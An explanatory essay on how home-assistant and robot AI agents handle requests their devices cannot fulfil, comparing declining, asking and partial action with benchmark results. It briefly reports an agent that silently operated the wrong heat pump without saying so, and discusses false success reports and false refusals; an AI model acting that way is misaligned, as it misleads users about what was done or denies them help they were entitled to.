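# What an AI agent should do when a request about its surroundings exceeds its capabilities

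## Requests about a room and the limits of its devices

A smart-home assistant, such as Amazon Alexa or Google Home, is a program that turns spoken requests into commands for household devices such as lamps, heaters, blinds and locks. Newer assistants run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and work as agents that look up what the home contains, choose an action, read the result and decide what to do next. They can also handle requests that do not mention a device. But an agent controls a limited set of devices, and its users do not always know which ones. Eventually someone will ask for a change that those devices cannot produce, so the designer must decide in advance how the agent should respond. The same problem comes up with robots and office software.

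Suppose a person sits down to read in a sunny room and says, "It's too bright in here." Grammatically, this is a statement of discomfort. It doesn't mention a lamp or a blind or specify how dark the room should be, but the person still expects something to happen. Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979, first published in 1975) describes the general pattern. A speaker can mean exactly what a sentence says and also something more, as when "I want you to do it" serves as "a request made by way of making a statement". Remarks of this kind are indirect requests. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives the nearest textbook parallel, "It's cold in here", which is literally a statement about the temperature but which a hearer can take as a request to close the window.

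Some robot designers have built this double meaning into their software. In *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, Briggs and Scheutz wrote rules that pair an utterance with two sets of beliefs, one for its literal meaning and one for what the speaker intends. When a person says "I need you to turn right", the literal set records that the person wants the robot to believe in this need, and the intended set records that the person wants the robot to be turning right. "It's too bright in here" can be split similarly into a belief about the room and a desire for less light. But while the robot can turn right with its own body, less light is a condition of the room, and the remark doesn't specify how to achieve it. An environment request, like this remark, asks for a change in the state of a place, such as its light, warmth or noise, whether or not it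 names a device.

A person who makes a request usually assumes that the hearer can comply. Asking a neighbour at dinner for the salt makes sense because both people can see that it is within the neighbour's reach. Someone talking to a house has much less evidence of what it can do.

Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for home assistants now regularly include remarks like the one about the bright room. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) tested their assistant on 30 indirect commands, including "it is too bright in the bedroom" and "the sun is glaring in my eyes in the bedroom". In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) had a language model rewrite explicit commands as remarks about how things feel. Their instruction to the model turned "Turn off the light in the kitchen" into "It is too bright in the kitchen", but the correct answer was still to switch off the lamp. Their system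 got 99.4 percent of the original commands exactly right and 70.3 percent of the remarks. Some of that drop may come from the rewriting itself, because the new sentence no longer identifies the lamp as the cause, and a person could just as naturally say it at noon with every lamp off.

### What the agent can reach

An actuator is anything through which an agent can change the world, such as a lamp switch, a motorised blind or a robot's gripper. A home assistant finds its actuators in a device registry, which lists the devices in the home and the operations and values each one allows. Masood and colleagues split this information between two records. The registry holds the operations and the type of value each one takes, and the device state holds the current settings and their permitted ranges. Their example home has a living-room lamp with a brightness from 0 to 100 and a thermostat that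 accepts 16 to 30°C. A program can use these two records to catch many mistakes before any device acts, such as a command to a bedroom air conditioner that does not exist.

However, neither record describes the room. An agent can learn from the registry that a lamp accepts a brightness of 60, but not how bright the room will be at that setting with the sun coming in. To predict that, the agent needs a model of how its devices affect their surroundings. It can then use the model to work out its reachable range, the set of states that its actuators can bring about from the present state. A request is infeasible when its intended result lies outside that range.

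A simple model of this kind is available for light. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, built a simulated home in which agents operate devices through commands modelled on Matter, an industry standard for smart-home equipment, and in which the devices then alter the temperature, humidity, air quality and light of each room. The light in a room, measured in lux, is

$$L = b_L + \sum_i c_i$$

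where $b_L$ is the room's baseline, such as daylight, and $c_i$ is the contribution of lamp $i$. A plain on/off lamp contributes 500 lux when it is on. A dimmable lamp contributes $500 \times \ell_i / 254$, where $\ell_i$ is its brightness level, a whole number from 0 to 254. A lamp that is off contributes nothing. The simulator recomputes this sum from scratch every tenth of a second, so that a lower lamp setting shows up in the room at once, whereas temperature builds up gradually and drifts back towards a baseline.

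Seo and colleagues offer the equation as a simplification for testing agents and don't claim that it is physically accurate. Each lamp adds light or adds nothing, so no command can make the room darker than its baseline. The simulated home can include a controller that opens and closes window coverings, but the equation adds only light from lamps to the baseline, so closing a covering at midday leaves the simulated room exactly as bright as before.

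Suppose daylight gives the bright room 700 lux. One dimmable lamp, set to level 127, half its maximum, adds 500 × 127/254 = 250 lux, for a total of 950. The person would be comfortable at about 300 lux, a drop of 650. The agent controls only the lamp. The window has a blind that would keep out most of the daylight, but someone has to pull it down by hand.

The agent can adjust the room's light from 700 lux with the lamp off to 1,200 lux with the lamp at full strength, in steps of about 2 lux. The person wants 300 lux, which is 400 below the minimum. The best the agent can do is switch the lamp off, which lowers the light by 250 lux, or about 38 percent of the 650-lux reduction the person wants. That percentage doesn't show whether 700 lux feels like any relief to someone squinting at a white page.

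The result depends on the time of day as much as on the equipment. Towards dusk, with daylight down to 100 lux and the lamp still at level 127, the room is at 350 lux. If the same person makes the same remark, this time the agent can dim the lamp to about level 102 and reach almost exactly 300 lux. So it makes little sense to label "it's too bright in here" as always feasible or always infeasible, even for a particular home.

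The agent also has to find these figures. In SimuHome, it can learn about the home only by calling tools, one of which returns a room's light level. That reading would be 950, with no breakdown into sun and lamp. If the agent knows the equation, it can look up the lamp's level and subtract 250 from the reading. Otherwise, it could switch the lamp off and take a second reading. The 300 is harder to find because no tool returns it and only the person knows it, probably not as a number.

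### Ways in which a request can fall short

The lamp and the hand-pulled blind are one case among several, and the cases call for different explanations to the person.

Sometimes the home has no relevant device. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSmartHome*, filmed people acting out requests in furnished rooms. In one recording, a son asks from another room about the humidity in his own, which has no device that can lower it. By their standard, the agent should explain this and leave the devices in the room where he is standing alone. The home that Lim and colleagues used for their tests has blinds in the bedroom but not in the living room, so an agent can act on a complaint about the sun only in the bedroom. A device can also be present but unusable. *Reject or Not?* (2025), a benchmark of requests that a voice assistant ought to turn down, includes a well-formed command to open a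 smart curtain that cannot respond because it has lost its connection.

In other homes the right device exists but is already at its limit. Seo and colleagues give the example of a person who says "The living room feels like a sauna" when all the cooling devices are running at their highest settings. The bright room is another such case if the lamp was already off, because the room is at 700 lux and the agent has nothing left to turn down. Explicit commands can also exceed a device's limits, such as a request to set a balcony light to 150 percent.

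In the worked example, the agent can achieve only part of the result the person wants, and existing tests help least with such cases. When a request only hints at what the person wants, SimuHome scores an agent by the direction of change. If the person finds the room too bright and it ends up darker, the agent has succeeded. Switching off the lamp therefore passes even if it leaves the room at 700 lux and the person still squinting. Masood and colleagues adopt a stricter rule for requests that contain a number. The system must refuse a value beyond the device's limit and may not substitute the nearest allowed value. Both rules make scoring easy, but neither fits a person who has a fairly definite result in mind, has not stated it, and could get about a third of it.

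An agent may also be unable to sense or predict what an action will do. *Sasha* (2023), a home assistant for loosely worded goals, had this problem with smart plugs. A plug switches whatever is plugged into it, so it is nearly impossible to predict from the device type alone how it will affect a person's goal. A name such as "humidifier_plug" largely solves the problem, but an unnamed plug in the bright room might power a floor lamp or a fan. Sensing can also fail. When an agent in SimuHome schedules a command, the simulator confirms that it has registered the command but does not check whether it will work. If the command later fails, the agent receives no error. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because real platforms have the same gap, since a device's state can change before the scheduled command runs. In cases like these, the requested result may be achievable, but the agent cannot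 tell.

Finally, an action can be possible but not permitted. Even if the blind had a motor, the household might have told the assistant never to move it while the baby sleeps. Masood and colleagues' system checks an action against the registry, the allowed values and the user's permissions, and refuses if any check fails. Briggs and Scheutz point out that permission is separate from ability. In their example, a robot asked for coffee says it is not permitted to serve any, which leaves open whether it could.

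These shortfalls are easy to confuse. The Trail system returns the same error label when a device is absent, when a value is out of range and when a request is ambiguous, such as "turn off the light" in a home with two lights. Ambiguity is a gap in the request rather than a limit of the devices. A single label is enough for counting right and wrong answers, but it does little to help a person decide whether to get up and pull the blind, reconnect the curtain or change a household rule. Time can also be an obstacle. In some of SimuHome's infeasible requests, the user wants two appliances to finish by a deadline, but one of them needs longer than that.

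### Three responses and two failures

For the bright room, designers have three main options. The agent can decline and explain that it controls only the lamp, while most of the light is coming through the window. It can ask a question, such as whether the person would like the lamp off even though the sun will still be strong, or whether someone could close the blind. Or it can switch off the lamp and add that it cannot control the daylight. Declining and asking are both forms of abstention, since the agent holds back from acting. Switching off the lamp is a partial action, which moves towards the intended result without reaching it. An agent can combine these by turning off the lamp and then asking about the blind, so the disagreement is mostly about what should come first.

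Supporters of all three would reject both silent failure and false reports of success. In a silent failure, the agent may take some action, but it does nothing useful and leaves the person to discover this. Seo and colleagues describe a model that was asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump the kitchen did not have. It ran the one in the living room and never mentioned the problem. An agent makes a false report of success if it switches off the lamp and announces that the room is now comfortably dark when the person can look up and see that it isn't. A false report is harder to catch when the person is elsewhere, or when the agent has scheduled the lamp to go off in an hour and treats the confirmation as proof that it will. Neither outcome earns credit in the SimuHome and OmniSmartHome tests, where an agent given an infeasible request passes only if it recognises that the request cannot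 succeed and explains the cause to the person.

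## The case for declining and saying why

Supporters of declining would apply that test rule to real homes. If an agent cannot produce the result a person wants, it should leave the devices as they are, tell the person it cannot do what they asked, and explain why. In the bright room, the person can do things the agent can't, such as pull the blind, move the chair or read somewhere else. To choose well, they need to know that 700 of the 950 lux come through the window, and the agent may know this better than they do. An agent that adjusts the lamp first delays that information, and the person may wait a minute to see whether the room will get darker.

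The request also supports declining, because the person asked for a darker room and did not mention the lamp. If adjusting the lamp cannot make the room dark enough, the agent has only weak grounds for touching it. That hardly matters with a lamp, but Masood and colleagues point out that a wrong command can leave an oven running unattended or a front door unlocked at night.

Jung and colleagues expect an agent that receives an infeasible request to answer in words, without operating anything. Their causes of infeasibility include "physical limits", which covers the bright room. When the times in a request conflict, Seo and colleagues also pass an agent that stops to ask a question.

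### Five conditions for accepting a request

To decline well, an agent has to know which obstacle it has met. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, designed a way for a robot to work this out. They start from the difference between understanding a request and accepting it. Someone who hears "Could you deliver the package?" can understand perfectly well what the speaker wants and still turn it down. Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts:

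1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do the task, both now and normally.
3. Goal priority and timing: it can do the task at this moment.
4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do this for this person.
5. Normative permissibility: doing the task would not break a principle, such as avoiding harm.

Their software checks these in a slightly different order. It first confirms that the person has asked the robot to do something, then looks for a stored plan that would achieve it. If it finds none, the robot replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." Next it applies a rule that combines role and permissibility:

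$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

The robot adopts a goal if it is obligated to achieve it and does not have permission to leave it undone. It has that permission whenever the goal might harm someone, including the robot itself. If the robot adopts the goal and then fails, the software looks up the recorded reason and includes it in the reply. If no reason was recorded, the robot can only say, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

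Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot standing at an edge. When a person told it to walk forward, the robot adopted the goal, checked for ground ahead with its sonar, found none and answered, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeated the command. The robot now had a stored belief about the drop, so the permissibility check failed before it tried anything, and it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The software treated the promise as an exception to the safety rule, and the robot walked forward at the next command.

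The failed check determined the wording each time, and the second reason gave the person something to answer, whereas a bare "no" would have left them to guess the reason. But this was a demonstration, and Briggs and Scheutz left tests with ordinary users for later. They also hand-wrote the code that turns a failed check into a sentence, case by case.

In the bright room, four of the conditions hold, but capacity does not. The assistant knows how to reduce light, nothing else competes for its attention, the speaker lives there, and no household rule prevents it from adjusting the lamp. It helps to ask about both current and normal capacity, because the assistant could do the job at dusk. It might reply, "I can't make it dark enough while the sun is on that window. I only control the lamp, and someone has to pull the blind by hand."

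To give that answer, the assistant needs an equivalent of the sonar check the robot used to test the ground before taking a step. Switching off the lamp to take a second light reading would already change the room, so an assistant that means to leave the room alone has to calculate how much of the light comes from the lamp. Without this calculation, it may conclude that it can meet the request, because it can dim a lamp.

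Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, treat inability as a separate ground for refusal. Their examples are a robot asked for a sandwich when its battery is empty and one asked when the kitchen contains no food. In their scheme, a machine considers whether a request is feasible before it considers safety, norms and efficiency. They would let users overrule many refusals, as when a passenger takes responsibility for an illegal U-turn, but not refusals based on inability, because a user's permission cannot make the task possible.

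According to Slavkovik and colleagues, a refusal on these grounds needs an "account", a record of what the machine tried and what it observed. In the bright room, this could be just the light reading and the lamp's share of it. Their position paper includes no experiments, and its ban on overruling assumes that the machine is right about its own limits. If the registry still lists a curtain as offline after someone has reconnected it, the account would help the homeowner notice the mistake, and they should be able to tell the assistant to try again.

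### Finding the part that no strategy can satisfy

Robotics researchers had already approached the problem through logic, with software that takes a written task and tries to build a control program guaranteed to carry it out. In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit observe that when no such program exists, methods of this kind do not usually tell the user what went wrong. They distinguish two cases. A task is unsatisfiable if the robot fails whatever happens around it, as when it has to patrol rooms that no route connects. It is unrealizable if the robot could succeed in some circumstances but something in its surroundings can prevent it, such as a person closing a door. For an unrealizable task, the software works out a "counterstrategy", a series of outside events that defeats the robot. The user can then play the robot's part against those events and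 see where the plan fails.

A standing instruction to keep the reading room below 300 lux would be unrealizable. The assistant could follow it on a dark day by keeping the lamp off, but on a sunny day the room would exceed the limit even without the lamp.

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that lets people give the task and receive the explanation in ordinary English. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes an extended version. It translates each sentence into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold and what must eventually happen, and records which sentence each formula came from.

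In one example, a user gives three instructions: stay out of the kitchen, visit the kitchen, and keep the camera on at all times. No program can satisfy all three, so the system looks for a minimal core, a set of requirements that can't all be met together but could be if any one were dropped. One method is to remove each requirement in turn and test the rest. If the rest becomes achievable, the removed requirement is part of the conflict and goes back in. If the rest is still impossible, the system discards that requirement. Here it discards the camera instruction and keeps the two about the kitchen. It then uses its record to quote those two sentences back to the user, along with the goal it cannot reach.

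The explanation often shows the user how to fix the problem. In a hospital example, the user tells the robot "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". The robot will fail as soon as the user walks into the kitchen. The user can solve this by deleting the second instruction or by telling the system to assume that the user will never enter the kitchen.

This procedure would help if the bright room had a motorised blind and a household rule against moving it during the baby's nap. Dropping the rule would make 300 lux achievable, so the assistant should mention it. With a hand-pulled blind, there is no such rule to drop, and the assistant has to explain the failure by the physics of the room. Lignos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since their system finds logical conflicts but does not explain failures caused by how a vehicle moves. In their user study, 14 people gave commands to a simulated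 search-and-rescue robot, and the system understood 94.1 percent of the 559 commands they analysed. The study did not test whether the explanations of impossible tasks helped anyone.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of physical limits. A language model translates the command into a logic that can express quantities and deadlines, and a filter splits the result into parts. For each part, the filter works backwards from the goal to compute the set of states from which the machine could reach it. If the machine's present state is outside that set, the part is infeasible. For the bright room, the filter would compute which rooms a lamp could bring to 300 lux, and a room with 700 lux of daylight would not be among them.

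To test the explanations, Choi and colleagues added an impossible requirement to a flight mission, that the machine be in two distant areas at once. The filter flagged only that requirement, and the language model then explained to the operator that the areas were too far apart and suggested visiting them separately or dropping one. In another test, a school bus had to finish its round between 8:30 and 9:00, but one of its stops was blocked by a zone that was closed until 9:00. ChatGPT-4o rated the mission feasible, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 rated it possibly feasible, and the filter rejected it. This was a single mission, and the models are well behind today's best, so it is weak evidence of what current models would detect. The filter also checks each part of a request separately, so it can miss conflicts between parts. For example, a person might want a room dim enough for reading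 and bright enough for a plant, and each requirement could pass even if the two conflict.

### Trail's refusals

Most home assistants have no model of the room to feed into such a calculation, only the device registry. The Trail system of Masood and colleagues bases its refusals on that. It uses a decision model, a language model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options instead of writing text, and asks it three questions in turn:

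- Which room does the request refer to?
- Which device in that room?
- Which operation on that device?

The options come from the registry, so Trail cannot choose a device that the home lacks. Each question also has a "none" option, to which the model can give probability when nothing on the list fits. Trail nevertheless follows the most probable real option at every step, even if "none" scores higher, and multiplies the three probabilities:

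$$c = p(\text{room}) \times p(\text{device} \mid \text{room}) \times p(\text{operation} \mid \text{room, device})$$

If $c$ is below a threshold, Trail refuses.

Suppose someone asks Trail to turn on the living-room fan in a home without one. With invented figures, the model might assign 0.95 to the living room. For the device, it might assign 0.65 to "none" and 0.30 to the air conditioner, the nearest real option, and then 0.90 to "turn on". The product for turning on the air conditioner is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 0.26, so Trail would refuse if the threshold were 0.5.

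The calculation works because Trail uses the 0.30 unchanged. If it ignored "none" and rescaled the remaining device options to add up to 1, the air conditioner would get 0.30/0.35 = 0.86. The product would rise to 0.73, and Trail would turn on the air conditioner.

Masood and colleagues used validation requests to set the real threshold at 0.27. The fan request would still narrowly fail. The threshold is fairly permissive, since a model that gives its chosen option only 0.65 at every step ends up at 0.275 and passes.

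They trained the model on 100,000 decisions, a quarter of which concerned the values to set. Up to half of the rest could have "none" as the right answer. They then compared Trail with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model they had trained to write device commands directly. The main test set extends HomeBench, an earlier collection of valid and invalid home commands. A second set of about 2,000 requests changes the home or the way the software describes it. The table gives the percentage of requests each system got exactly right.

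| Test | Trail | Trained Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| Changed homes, all requests | 85.3 | 69.8 |
| Capability hidden or unknown (refusal is correct) | 88.5 | 24.5 |
| Unfamiliar or missing capability | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Change that may exceed the device's range | 99.5 | 47.0 |

The gap between Trail and the direct model is widest on the test where refusal is the only correct answer. Masood and colleagues suggest that the direct model relies on patterns from its training, whereas Trail reads the current registry. A system could score 100 percent on this test by refusing every request, but Trail's results on the other tests show that it doesn't refuse everything. Sasha, an earlier assistant for loosely worded goals, first uses a language model to check whether the devices can do the job. When Masood and colleagues rebuilt Sasha on the untrained version of Qwen3.5-4B,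 it scored 63.0 percent on the same test but only 46.3 percent across all the changed homes.

Before Masood and colleagues removed faulty entries from the main test set, 6,586 of its 12,318 single requests asked for a device or feature that the home did not have. But they break the results down by wording and not by validity, so the figures do not show how often Trail wrongly refused or wrongly acted.

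Trail uses a single error label that doesn't say why it declined a request, although the system has enough information to give a reason. In the fan example, it assigned most of the probability to "none" at the device question, which is enough to tell the person that the living room has no fan. A designer could add that explanation with little extra work.

### When the right device is too weak

An agent's confidence that a person means the lamp doesn't show that the lamp can solve the problem. Suppose someone says "It's too bright in here" at noon with the lamp on. Trail might give the room 0.97, the lamp 0.90 and "turn off" 0.92, for a product of 0.80. It would switch off the lamp, leave the room at 700 lux and report no problem. Its training makes this more likely because the remarks about brightness were rewritten from lamp commands and the simulated homes have no daylight, so the model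 never saw a case in which the lamp was on but sunlight was making the room too bright.

Under a policy of declining, the agent therefore has to make a second check after the device passes the first, comparing the best result the device can produce with the result the person wants.

However, only the person knows how dark they want the room. If the assistant assumes 300 lux but the person would have accepted 700, declining is a false refusal, which means turning down a request that something available could have served. The policy is easier to defend if the lamp was already off, because the assistant can then decline without knowing how dark the person wants the room.

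### Naming the obstacle and a next step

Supporters of declining argue that a good refusal is partly helpful, because it identifies the obstacle and tells the person what they can do about it. This is their answer to the complaint that refusal doesn't help, as when someone asks an agent for less light and gets an explanation instead.

Some refusals can only explain why the request is impossible. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should hold back, includes the model reply "I cannot do that because a chair cannot physically fit inside a mug." In a home, there is usually another way to get the result, and *Empty Commitments* (2026) includes an instruction that covers this. When an automatic check finds that an assistant's draft reply promises or claims something false, the rewritten reply must state plainly what the assistant cannot do and, where this helps, how the user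 can get the result without the assistant. It may not promise any later action that the assistant has not already set up. For example, an assistant could tell someone in a bright room to pull down the blind, but it could not offer to dim the lamp at sunset unless it had already scheduled the command.

How people take such a reply will depend partly on its wording, but good wording won't help someone who can't do what it suggests. Someone who is ill in bed may be unable to reach the blind, and may have bought a voice assistant for that reason. It might be more useful to send a message to someone else in the house. A person who can reach the blind may still wonder why the assistant explained accurately where the light was coming from but left the lamp on, adding 250 lux that nobody wants.

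## The case for asking a question first

An assistant that explains the sunlight and leaves the lamp on has assumed that the person wants the whole room darker, which they didn't say. They might be reading on a tablet and bothered by the reflection of the lamp behind their chair. The assistant could remove that reflection by switching off the lamp, even though the room would stay at 700 lux, so refusing would be a mistake even with a good explanation. The assistant could avoid this mistake by asking, "Is the whole room too bright, or is something reflecting on your screen?"

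The argument for asking first is that many requests look infeasible only because the agent has guessed what the person wants. In the bright room, the 300 lux target is such a guess. Someone who would be content with 700 lux, or who minds only the reflection, wants something the lamp can provide. The room, the lamp and the wording of the request are the same in each case, so the agent can't work out from them what the person wants.

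Asking also leaves the room as it was, and the question can include everything a good refusal would. The assistant could reply, "Most of the light is coming through the window, and I can't move the blind. Would it help if I turned the lamp off?" This tells the user enough to pull the blind themselves if they prefer, or they can say yes if the problem is a reflection on their tablet.

### Sasha's second try

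The clarifying step in *Sasha*, published in a journal in 2024, is an early version of this idea. Before planning anything, Sasha gives a language model the person's command and a list of the devices in the home, and asks whether any of them is relevant. If one is, Sasha proceeds without asking the person anything. If not, it tells the person it found nothing relevant, invites them to say more, and repeats the check with their answer added.

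Suppose someone says "I'm tired". In a home with a coffee maker, the model connects tiredness with coffee and Sasha moves on to planning. In a home with only lights, the model will probably find nothing relevant, so Sasha reports this and asks for more information. If the person adds "I need help waking up", the model can connect waking up with bright light, and the request succeeds. But if the person adds "I could really use some coffee", the second check fails too, and Sasha takes no action. Without the check, the model would have switched on the entry light and justified this as creating an energising atmosphere in which to get ready for coffee.

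The second check makes this more than a polite refusal. But Sasha asks only when it finds no relevant device, which is a narrow condition. It never asks in the home with the coffee maker, although someone tired at eleven at night may well want the lights dimmed instead. It wouldn't ask in the bright room either, because a lamp is relevant to a complaint about light.

Sasha's designers added the step because people in their survey had rated false actions worst. The system makes a false action when it plans something in a home with no relevant device, and a false refusal when it plans nothing in a home that has one. The designers tested 40 loosely worded commands in each of three simulated homes, the simplest of which had only lights. Without the step, GPT-4 made false actions in 16 percent of cases and no false refusals. With it, false actions fell to 1 percent and false refusals rose to 4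 percent, raising overall accuracy from 84 to 95 percent.

Those figures come from a version in which the model was given only a list of device names. When it was also given every device's settings, false actions fell by the same 15 points, but false refusals rose by 7. Combining the check with the next step, in which the model selects the devices to use, reduced false actions less, by 12 points at most. With the separate check, the older GPT-3.5's false actions also fell, from 32 to 16 percent, while its false refusals rose by 3 points.

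However, nobody answered Sasha's questions in this test. It measures how well the model checks for relevant devices, so an agent that declined after a failed check, without asking anything, would have scored the same. A follow-up answer would probably have prevented some of the additional false refusals, as in the example of the tired person and the lights, but we can't tell from this test how many. The question would not come up often. Sasha rejected about 6 percent of 198 commands, including "Goodbye, Sasha", when seven people tried it in a furnished lab.

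### Deciding when to ask

An agent may also need to ask because it is unsure which action the person means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced an influential method for handling this doubt, called KnowNo. A language model proposes several possible next actions and assigns a probability to each. The model may assign 0.9 to actions that are right much less than 90% of the time, so KnowNo calibrates the probabilities with a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

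The designer collects $n$ example requests for which the right action is known. For each one, the designer records how far the model's probability for the right action fell short of 1, which gives a score $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the request and $y_i$ the right action. The designer then chooses an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$ and finds $\hat q$, the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ when the scores run from smallest to largest. For a new request $x$, the robot keeps every action whose probability is high enough:

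$$C(x) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \geq 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If new requests resemble the examples, the robot's set of candidate actions will include the right one with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The robot acts if only one action remains in the set and asks the person to choose if there is more than one.

Suppose there are 99 examples and the designer accepts a 10 percent error rate. The relevant score is the 90th smallest. If that is 0.80, the assistant keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.20. For "It's too bright in here", the model might assign invented probabilities of 0.50 to switching the lamp off, 0.30 to dimming it and 0.12 to leaving it alone. Two actions remain, so the assistant asks whether the person wants the lamp off or just dimmer. If the designer accepts only a 5 percent error rate, the relevant score is the 95th smallest. If that is 0.90, the cut-off drops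 to 0.10 and leaving the lamp alone also qualifies. Accepting fewer errors therefore means that the assistant keeps more actions and has to ask more often.

In the sunny room, though, "off or dimmer?" is a poor question, because the room stays at 700 lux or more whatever the person answers. The calibration covers what the person probably means, not whether any of the actions would be enough. The guarantee also assumes that the right action is among those the model proposed. To handle infeasible requests, the designer would have to include "explain that this can't be done" as an option and calibrate on requests where that is the right answer.

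*Take That for Me* (2025) describes another early method, CLARA, which sorts commands into clear ones and those that are "ambiguous or impossible". That grouping is reasonable for deciding whether to pause, since an agent should not rush into action in either case. The agent then needs to tell ambiguous commands from impossible ones, because an answer from the person can resolve an ambiguity but may not help with an impossible command.

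More recent work teaches agents which missing details to ask about. *AmbiK* (2025), a set of 2,000 paired kitchen instructions, gives an ambiguous and a clear version of each task, along with a clarifying question and its answer. It groups the ambiguous tasks by whether the missing detail depends on the person's preferences, common sense or safety, and the group determines whether a good model should ask. For instance, a robot can only find out which of two teas somebody likes by asking, but it shouldn't need to ask whether the milk goes back in the fridge.

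Other researchers have built asking into the robot itself. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) pairs a model that interprets images and language with a second model that produces movements. If a person says "Give me the mug" and there are several on the table, the first model asks which one before the second moves the arm. Its designers tested the system on 11 real-world tasks. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), the agent learns through trial and reward (reinforcement learning), and asking a question is one of the actions it can try.

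An agent that can ask freely may ask too much, so some designers set a limit. *ZeroHero* (2026) limits the number of questions for its small household agents and for a second model, called the expert, that receives the same input. The expert's written instructions tell it to ask when a request leaves out a destination, a quantity or a treatment such as heating or cleaning, and never to ask for something the person has already told it. Once it has used up its questions, it is told "you must act physically". This rule makes sense for a task that the agent can finish, because it prevents endless conversation. With an infeasible request, it would force the agent to take an action that cannot fulfill the request, so a home assistant with a question limit also needs permission to stop.

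The choice of question matters as well. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, start from information gain, the amount by which an answer can be expected to reduce uncertainty. If a living room has four lamps and the person is equally likely to mean any of them, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If two lamps are white and two are black, asking about the colour halves the candidates and gains 1 bit. If three are round and one is square, asking about the shape gains only about 0.8 bits on average. Asking for the serial number would gain the full 2 bits, but hardly anyone could answer. Terashima and colleagues therefore combine information gain with how easily a person can answer, because a wrong or hesitant reply only leads to more questions. By the same reasoning, an assistant should ask whether there is a reflection on the person's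 screen, which most people can answer, rather than how many lux they want, even though a truthful answer to the second question would settle everything.

*CIRRA* (2026) comes closest to what is needed in the bright room. This household robot gives a language model a list of its skills, the places in the home and the current state of its surroundings. The model checks whether each action in the request matches exactly one skill and whether its location is clear. If not, the robot asks a question and offers answers drawn only from what it can do and where it can go. That avoids an exchange in which an agent asks what the person would like, the person says "close the blind", and the agent replies that it can't.

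A list of skills, like Trail's device registry, shows what an agent can attempt but not whether that will be enough. Offering only the options the agent can carry out can also hide the problem. Somebody who is asked only "lamp off or lamp dimmer?" may not realise that they would have to adjust the blind themselves. The agent should therefore state its limit in the question, even if it can't offer a way round it.

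### Looking before asking

Asking the person a question that the agent could answer itself gives them unnecessary work. If a home has two lights and the person says "turn off the light", the agent can check which ones are on. If only one is on, the agent doesn't need to ask.

*SMH-Bench*, a benchmark released in June 2026, includes 150 ambiguous requests among its 1,100 smart-home tasks. There are 50 of each kind: complaints such as "The room is too dark", plans such as "I am going to rest for a while", and commands with a missing detail, such as "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", which doesn't say for how long. Half are set in small homes with an average of five or six devices, and the rest in larger ones, up to a 31-room home with 135 devices. The designers used a simulator to check that requests labelled as needing a question did need one in that home.

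An agent can lose marks for asking a poor question. GPT-5 judges each question using the original request, a summary of the home and the conversation so far. A question passes if it has a clear focus and concerns important missing information, such as the device, the action or the time. It fails if the answer is already available, if the request was clear enough to carry out, or if the question is too broad, such as "What do you want to do?" Sasha's invitation to "provide more information" might well fail this test. In a blind check of 200 sampled responses to ambiguous requests and factual queries, human experts agreed with the judge 98 percent of the time. If the task continues after the question, the agent must also use the answer. In the oven example, the agent has to ask how long to reheat the food, and when the user says five minutes, it has to start reheating for 300 seconds.

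The designers tested 13 models in two settings. In Direct Reasoning (DR), the model receives a full description of the home, including every device's current state and allowed commands, and replies in a fixed data format without looking anything up. In the Environment-Interactive Agent setting (EIA), the model starts with only a list of rooms and devices, uses tools to check and operate the devices, and talks to the user in ordinary language. The table shows the success rates of six of the models on the ambiguous requests, in percent.

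| Model | DR | EIA | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3 | 91.3 | +30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 92.0 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0 | 84.7 | +6.7 |
| GLM-5 | 49.3 | 83.3 | +34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.7 | 72.0 | +27.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.7 | 52.0 | −8.7 |

Twelve of the 13 models did better in EIA than in DR, and MiniMax-M2.7 was the exception. In the largest home, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 50.0 to 93.3 percent. The gain can't come from extra information, because the models in DR already had all the facts that the models in EIA had to look up. Looking things up one at a time may help a model concentrate on the few devices that matter. The freer form of reply may also account for part of the gain.

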